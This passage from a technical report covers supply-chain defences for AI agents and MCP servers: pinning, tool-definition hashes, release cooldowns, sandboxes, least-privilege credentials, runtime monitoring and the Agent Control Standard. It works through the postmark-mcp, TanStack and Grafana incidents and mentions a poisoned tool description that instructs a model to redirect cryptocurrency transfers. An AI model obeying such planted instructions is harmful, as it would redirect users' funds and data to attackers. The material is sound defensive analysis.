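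| Pin | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | The label of the release | The content, if the source allows replacement; the package's dependencies |
| Lock file | Exact versions of a package and its dependencies, usually with hashes | Anything the program downloads while it runs |
| Content hash | Every byte of one file or container image | Dependencies and data stored elsewhere |
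| Commit ID | The source code at one point in its history | Build tools and outside dependencies, and therefore the built program |
| Hash of tool definitions | The text that the model reads | The code behind the tools and the results it returns |

How reliable a version label is depends on the source. npm doesn't let publishers reuse a version number, but the owner of a Git tag or container tag can move it to different content. For a local MCP server, a team needs both a lock file with hashes and a hash of the tool definitions.

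Suppose that ledger-mail, the invented server from the sample inventory entry, describes its send_invoice tool as "Sends an invoice to the customer." The approved definitions have the hash b71c…. The description later changes to "Sends an invoice to the customer and a copy to the archive address." The client fetches the tool list and computes a new hash, 09e4…, which doesn't match. It blocks the server's tools and shows a reviewer the old and new text, where the extra recipient is easy to spot. Correcting a spelling mistake would also change the hash, so harmless edits take some review time too.

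Both hashes must come from the same form of the data. Two programs can write the same number as 1 and 1.0, which produces different hashes, so Sharif's draft requires a standard form of JSON. The July 2026 revision of MCP also helps, since servers should now return their tools in a fixed order and the list no longer varies between connections. The hash should also cover a tool's annotations, such as a label that marks it as read-only. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted hints by default (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but some may still use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

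Clients can subscribe to notifications that a tool list has changed. A malicious server can withhold them, so the client should compare hashes every time it fetches the list.

A client can't pin the code behind a remote server, because that code stays on the supplier's machines. The version number in the server's replies doesn't verify which code is running, because the server supplies that number itself. A team that wants to pin the code has to run its own copy of the server from a pinned package or container image.

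### Versioned prompts and staged changes

Prompts are text, so a team can manage them with the tools it uses for code. The team keeps each prompt under version control, has a second person approve changes, and releases the approved text with a hash, which it also records in the AIBOM. The agent recomputes the hash when it loads the prompt and rejects the prompt if the hashes don't match. In Velida's health-data agent, this would catch an edit made directly in the cloud configuration store, as long as whoever can edit the prompt there can't also edit the expected hash.

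A reviewer may still approve a bad change, but staged rollout limits how many users it reaches. A team might give a new prompt to 5% of sessions for a day and compare the tools called, the addresses contacted and the error rate with those of the old prompt. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the deployment system automatically restores the previous approved version. This works best for changes in behaviour that show up quickly. An instruction that takes effect only after a rare trigger could pass the trial, and a rollback can't recall emails the agent has already sent.

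### Who a pin would have protected from postmark-mcp

Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp was the first malicious release, according to Koi (which discovered it), the email company Postmark and OSV's public vulnerability database entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). In *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, Snyk compared the code in 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found one notable change, a line that added the attacker's address as a hidden recipient of every email.

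A count of clean releases is poor evidence of a track record. Koi stresses that developers had come to trust postmark-mcp over 15 clean versions, but those versions covered only about two days. Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates 1.0.16 to 17 September.

Users who had pinned 1.0.15 or earlier were safe as long as they kept the pin, while those who accepted automatic updates got the malicious code at their next update. Pinning did not protect users who first installed 1.0.16 or later. Koi points out that installed copies kept running even after the package was removed from npm, so the removal did not help anyone who already had it.

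Hashing the tool definitions would not have detected the change either, because the added line was inside the function that sends the email, and the definition the model reads stayed the same.

Requiring a provenance attestation from Postmark's repository would have worked better than any pin. Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, so the impostor could not have produced one, and a team with this rule would have refused every version, including the clean ones.

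### Waiting before updating

Pinning delays security fixes as well as attacks. If a pinned version has a known vulnerability, the agent stays exposed until someone reviews the fix and updates the pin. A minimum release age, often called a cooldown, is a compromise. The update tool waits until a release reaches a set age before proposing or installing it, which gives researchers time to find malicious releases.

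A one-day minimum age would have been long enough to block the compromised TanStack versions. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, an outside researcher detected the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, the maintainers deprecated the versions within the hour, and npm removed them later that evening. With a one-day minimum, the earliest of the 84 versions would have become eligible at 19:20 UTC on 12 May, after npm had removed it. A one-hour minimum might have failed, because npm still installs deprecated versions with only a warning.

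For postmark-mcp, a one-week minimum may have been slightly too short. Version 1.0.16 would have become eligible for installation on 24 September, and Snyk reports that the package was gone from npm on 25 September. A two-week minimum would have blocked it.

The 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample suggest that most attacks are closer to TanStack, as they stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict minimum age of one day would have kept out 36 of them, and seven days would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. The true protection is probably lower, because the sample includes only documented incidents and so misses attacks that nobody has noticed.

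The benefit of a delay doesn't depend entirely on somebody else installing the release first and being harmed. An outside researcher found the TanStack attack, and Koi's automated analysis flagged postmark-mcp. Malicious code that stays inactive until it reaches a particular company would be harder to find in these ways, even with a longer delay.

Adoption of release-age delays is still limited. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) covers 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. Of these, 135 (9.2%) set a delay between July 2025, when the feature became generally available, and April 2026. The most common delay was seven days, and none of the 135 had abandoned the feature entirely by the end of the period. The study did not test how many attacks the delays stopped.

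Since version 11, pnpm has applied a minimum release age of one day by default, but it accepts a younger release if no older one satisfies the request. In current versions, setting the minimum explicitly removes that exception. Urgent security fixes then need a manual exemption, which should name the exact version. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. A user of pnpm's evidence rule had good reason to exempt the maintainers' version 0.30.3, but exempting the whole package would also have let in 0.30.4, which an attacker published.

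## Limiting and detecting damage from a component that passed the checks

A component can have a valid signature, match its pinned hash and still be malicious. Under ASI04's zero-trust control, OWASP recommends that teams design for that case. A team works out what each component can read, what it can change and where it can send data, then removes any access the component doesn't need for its job.

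MCP servers often start with far too much access. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) points out that many local servers run as child processes of the agent and inherit its operating-system privileges. A server that only tells the time can therefore read the user's SSH keys. Instructions to the model are a weak defence. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded in tests that relied on them. Malicious code inside a server can also read files without involving the model.

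### Restricting files, system calls and destinations

A sandbox enforces limits from outside the component. The sandbox exposes only the directories the component needs, read-only where possible. It can also restrict system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel, such as to open a file, start another program or use the network. Snowpark, which runs users' code on the data platform Snowflake, does this with gVisor, a program that intercepts most Linux system calls and handles them itself so fewer reach the kernel. *SNAS* (2026) describes how Snowpark also restricts network access. Administrators list the permitted hostnames or address ranges, and the system converts them to IP addresses and ports, signs the policy and sends it to the machines that enforce it.

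AgentBound does something similar for MCP servers. Each server has a manifest of the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves specific directories, environment variables and hosts, and a Docker container blocks everything else. The server's code doesn't have to change.

In the published version, *AgentBound* (2026), the sandbox blocked all nine attacks that tried to exceed a server's permissions. It didn't stop a poisoned description containing instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server, or an SQL injection against a database the server was supposed to use. The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each operation.

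A language model can reduce the work of writing the manifests by drafting them from the source code. Bühler and colleagues sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers. Most didn't reply, but 17 accepted their draft and four rejected it, so a person should still review each draft.

AgentBound's container installs the package before setting up its firewall, so a malicious install script could send out anything it can read inside the container. The s1ngularity malware ran at installation. A team can close this gap by building the container image in advance, in an environment that holds no secrets.

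MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source tool from Meta, enforces per-server policies through eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the Linux kernel. Its policies cover files, programs and network destinations, and it can reapply them on every call. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a WebAssembly sandbox that gives a tool selected environment variables and one directory, and denies or mediates network access by default. Tools that can't run in WebAssembly still need an operating-system sandbox.

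### Leaks through a permitted destination

An egress allowlist would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because it sent its hidden copies through the email service it was supposed to use. Aun and colleagues tested this weakness by using a language model to write malicious variants of a note-reading tool. They kept the 91 that still did the tool's normal job and leaked planted data when nothing stopped them. An egress allowlist stopped all 71 that sent the data to an attacker's host and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host. The overall rate of 78% is a poor guide to real attacks, because the researchers chose the mix of variants, but the failure to stop any of the 20 is expected because allowlists don't block traffic to permitted hosts.

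The main experiment used five MCP servers, for documents, databases, web access, code checking and mail. The researchers wrote signed updates with hidden code and planted random markers in protected data. A run counted as a leak if a marker reached a destination that wasn't cleared to receive it. They tested each defence on 51 attack cases, running each case three times.

| Defence | Runs that leaked |
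|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 of 153 (74.5%) |
| The same, with sensitivity labels on tool outputs | 108 of 153 (70.6%) |
| The same, with a sandbox and egress allowlist | 51 of 153 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a new process for every call | 15 of 153 (9.8%) |
| Data isolation without separation by destination | 9 of 153 (5.9%) |
| Full data isolation | 0 of 153 |

The full method, germline execution, controls which data the tool's code receives. A clean process loads the tool but never receives user data. For each call, the system makes disposable copies of that process and gives each copy only the data its destination is allowed to receive. Suppose a call involves an invoice and a salary sheet, and an outside text-recognition service is allowed to receive only the invoice. The copy that contacts the service never receives the salary sheet, so hidden code in that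 copy can't send it. The system deletes every copy after the call. A tool can still save data between calls, but only in storage that the system controls, and a later copy receives that data only if its destination is allowed to receive it.

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took 97. Four unmodified official MCP servers gave the same output as before across 780 calls, except for the clock value in a time tool. Their median latencies rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110, a small delay compared with the time a model takes to respond.

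Aun and colleagues wrote or generated all the attacks themselves, so the zero result alone is limited evidence. They also prove that the method prevents such leaks for any tool code, provided that the kernel and the program that relays requests work correctly, the clean process has never held user data, and function names and arguments contain nothing secret. The operator also has to label the data and decide which destinations may receive which labels, and a wrong label can let data out.

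The proof doesn't cover leaks through the timing of requests. The system can't copy a remote server's process, so it has to treat every reply as containing the most sensitive data the server may receive. In the tests, this blocked some harmless posts. The method also doesn't stop harmful commands to a permitted destination, such as deleting records, so a team needs separate rules for which actions a component may take.

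A simpler defence is to make a rule depend on what a program has already done. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) includes a policy that stops a program from sending data to a given destination after it has read a sensitive file. This policy suits tools that never need to do both, but it would interfere with a tool that has to read confidential invoices and send them.

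### Credentials that limit the damage

A sandbox controls what a server can reach from its own machine, but the server's credentials determine what it can do on other systems. Each credential should permit only the actions the component needs. OWASP warns in its MCP Top 10 that loosely defined permissions often expand over time, so teams should review them regularly. Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. If each agent has its own identity, the team can cut off one agent without stopping the others and can see in the logs which agent acted.

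A server also shouldn't pass a user's token on to other services. If it does, the server has all the access that token gives, and the receiving service can't tell the user's requests from the server's. The server should instead get its own narrower token for each service.

The table illustrates the difference these rules make by listing what an attacker gains from a malicious version of ledger-mail, a hypothetical server that sends invoices and looks up contacts.

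| | Broad access | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A finance manager's token, with no expiry date | The server's own token, which lasts ten minutes |
| Mail the attacker can read | The manager's whole mailbox | Only the invoices the agent passes to the server |
| Mail the attacker can send | Anything, to anyone, in the manager's name | Messages from the invoice address to existing customers |
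| Other data | Every file and key the agent can read | The customer contact list |
| Access after the server is shut down | Continues until someone revokes the token | Ends within ten minutes |

The company's mail gateway has to enforce the recipient rule, because malicious code inside the server could ignore it. The gateway would then block a hidden copy to an outside address. An attacker could still send customers false invoices with different bank details, so a person should approve any such change.

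Bühler and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found over-privileged MCP servers to be widespread. According to the manifests generated in their own analysis of 296 popular servers, 83.1% need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, and 74.1% read files. Needing this access doesn't prove that a server has too much of it. But developers often keep API keys in environment variables, so giving a server every variable would expose keys it never uses. One developer replied that the manifest should name the exact variables.

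Short token lifetimes don't help while malicious code is running, because the code gets each new token when the server does and can use it immediately, as the TanStack attackers did with the release workflow's token. Expiry helps once the code has stopped, or when an attacker saves a token for later.

Fixed permissions also can't account for what an agent has just read. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* gives the example of a Slack token that is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous after the agent has opened a confidential document. To catch this, a team needs checks that track the whole session.

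### Checking components while they run

ASI04 recommends repeating the hash and signature checks at runtime. This detects a file, prompt or tool definition that has changed since approval, but not code that was malicious from the start. Hashing a file on disk also doesn't detect changes to the program in memory.

Behavioural monitoring compares what a component does with what it normally does. Warning signs include a new network address, an unusual number of messages or the first use of a permission. Monitoring can expose a component whose files never changed, but it can miss an attack that looks like ordinary work.

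Measured detection rates are low. Aun and colleagues wrote 52 malicious releases. A static scan flagged only one after they disguised the code, and a test that made three calls with decoy data flagged 28. Germline execution raises an alarm at runtime when copies of the same tool send different requests, which happened in 12 of the 153 attack runs. It prevents the leak even when it raises no alarm.

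It raised no false alarms in the three benign sessions, but that is weak evidence because only two of the 33 calls in each session used more than one copy, so only six calls could have raised one. In a separate test, a harmless tool that counted its own calls set off the alarm, and a replay then traced the difference to the tool's stored data.

Researchers have largely not measured how well slow attacks can be detected. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. For example, a malicious tool could plant a false entry in an agent's memory that affects a different task weeks later. The survey also found no published defence against slow attacks on the wider ecosystem of tools and suppliers, though it largely excludes industry products.

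Checks before each call differ greatly in speed. In *Governed MCP* (2026), fixed rules such as input validation, permission levels and rate limits each took less than two microseconds, while a model that judged the meaning of a call took 358 milliseconds. A team can therefore apply fixed rules to every call and save model-based checks for risky ones, such as payments and deletions.

### The Agent Control Standard

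MCP has no layer that decides whether a particular call may go ahead. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the host application is a good place to make this decision because it can check a call before it has any irreversible effect. However, they find that existing defences give the host layer little protection.

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) aims to fill the gap. It launched as an open-source project in May 2026, and OWASP announced in September that its GenAI Security Project had taken over the standard. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with the same initials.

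The *Agent Control Standard* defines how an agent platform reports its actions to a separate program, the Guardian, which applies the company's policy. The May text of version 0.1.0 lists 16 points at which the platform can query the Guardian, including the start of a session, a user's message, a tool call, its result and a write to memory. The Guardian can return allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. Each step also goes into a log, where a running hash links each entry to the previous ones so that later tampering can be detected.

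Much of what ASI04 recommends is optional in the standard. The mandatory core requires only about six of the 16 points and no component inventory. One optional profile adds an inventory at the start of each session, and an extension to it reports components that the agent adds or changes later. A team that loads tools dynamically needs both. Another profile requires the log to include a hash of each request's content, which the core only recommends.

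ACS also doesn't supply the policies, and it covers only what passes between the agent and its tools. The Guardian would have received the agent's normal call to postmark-mcp to send an email, but not the extra recipient that the server's code added afterwards. The team still needs a sandbox and a mail gateway to control what happens inside and beyond the server.

### Switching a component off

A kill switch has to work at a point every deployment uses, such as a shared gateway or a central allowlist. It should also stop copies of the component that are already running. A team can test it by disabling a harmless tool and timing how long it takes for every agent to lose access.

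Some systems can suspend a component automatically. In simulations by Aun and colleagues, a harmless tool with random unexplained differences on 3% of its calls had a 2.4% chance of being wrongly suspended within 10,000 calls. The chance was higher when the differences came in bursts. Automatic suspension is therefore easier to justify for a tool the business can do without for an hour.

Once the switch has worked, the order of the remaining steps matters:

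1. Isolate the affected machines and agents, and stop any malicious process.
2. Preserve evidence by copying disks, memory and logs before cleaning anything.
3. Revoke every credential the component could have read, including those with no sign of misuse.
4. Rotate credentials by issuing new ones to clean systems only, because malicious code that is still running could steal them too.
5. Restore approved versions of code, prompts and agent memory, then reopen access gradually.

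Uninstalling the component doesn't undo what it has already done. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) reports that the malware copied itself into the settings folders of Claude Code, a coding agent, and the editor Visual Studio Code. Those files stayed after a user removed the package, and one hooked into every tool event in Claude Code. The attacker also keeps stolen credentials and sent messages.

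According to Akamai, the TanStack malware also started a background process that used the stolen token and wiped the user's home directory if someone revoked the token. BeyondMachines' *TanStack npm Packages Compromised in "Mini Shai-Hulud" Supply Chain Attack* describes the same mechanism and advises victims to stop the process and remove the planted files before rotating credentials. Copying the disk first would preserve those files as evidence. Pausing or switching off the machine is safer than disconnecting it from the network, because similar malware could treat a lost connection as a revoked token.

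Waiting to revoke is also risky, because the attacker can use the stolen token from elsewhere in the meantime. If the token gives access to production systems and nobody can reach the infected machine quickly, it may be better to revoke the token immediately and risk the home directory.

### What one missed credential cost Grafana Labs

On 11 May 2026, the TanStack malware ran on the build machines of Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company rotated the credentials it believed had leaked, but its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company missed one. Exactly 60 hours after the malware first ran, an attacker used that credential to make a malicious commit, and later that day began copying the company's repositories. Grafana Labs then received a ransom demand and refused to pay. A token that lasted an hour would have expired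 long before the attacker used it.

Grafana Labs confirmed the compromise at 17:39 UTC on 16 May and had suspended all its GitHub applications by 21:10. Suspending them on 11 May would probably have disabled the missed credential, which belonged to an automated GitHub account. It would also have interrupted development, but for much less time than the later response did. The company froze all non-critical code and deployment changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze on 26 May. Staff audited 280 GitHub applications, scanned 1,200 repositories and reviewed thousands of code changes.

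The attacker obtained private source code and some business contact details. Grafana Labs found no access to customers' production systems. Mandiant, a security firm the company hired for an independent audit, found no evidence of tampering in the code delivered to users. Before reopening a repository, Grafana Labs required a full review and a switch to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.
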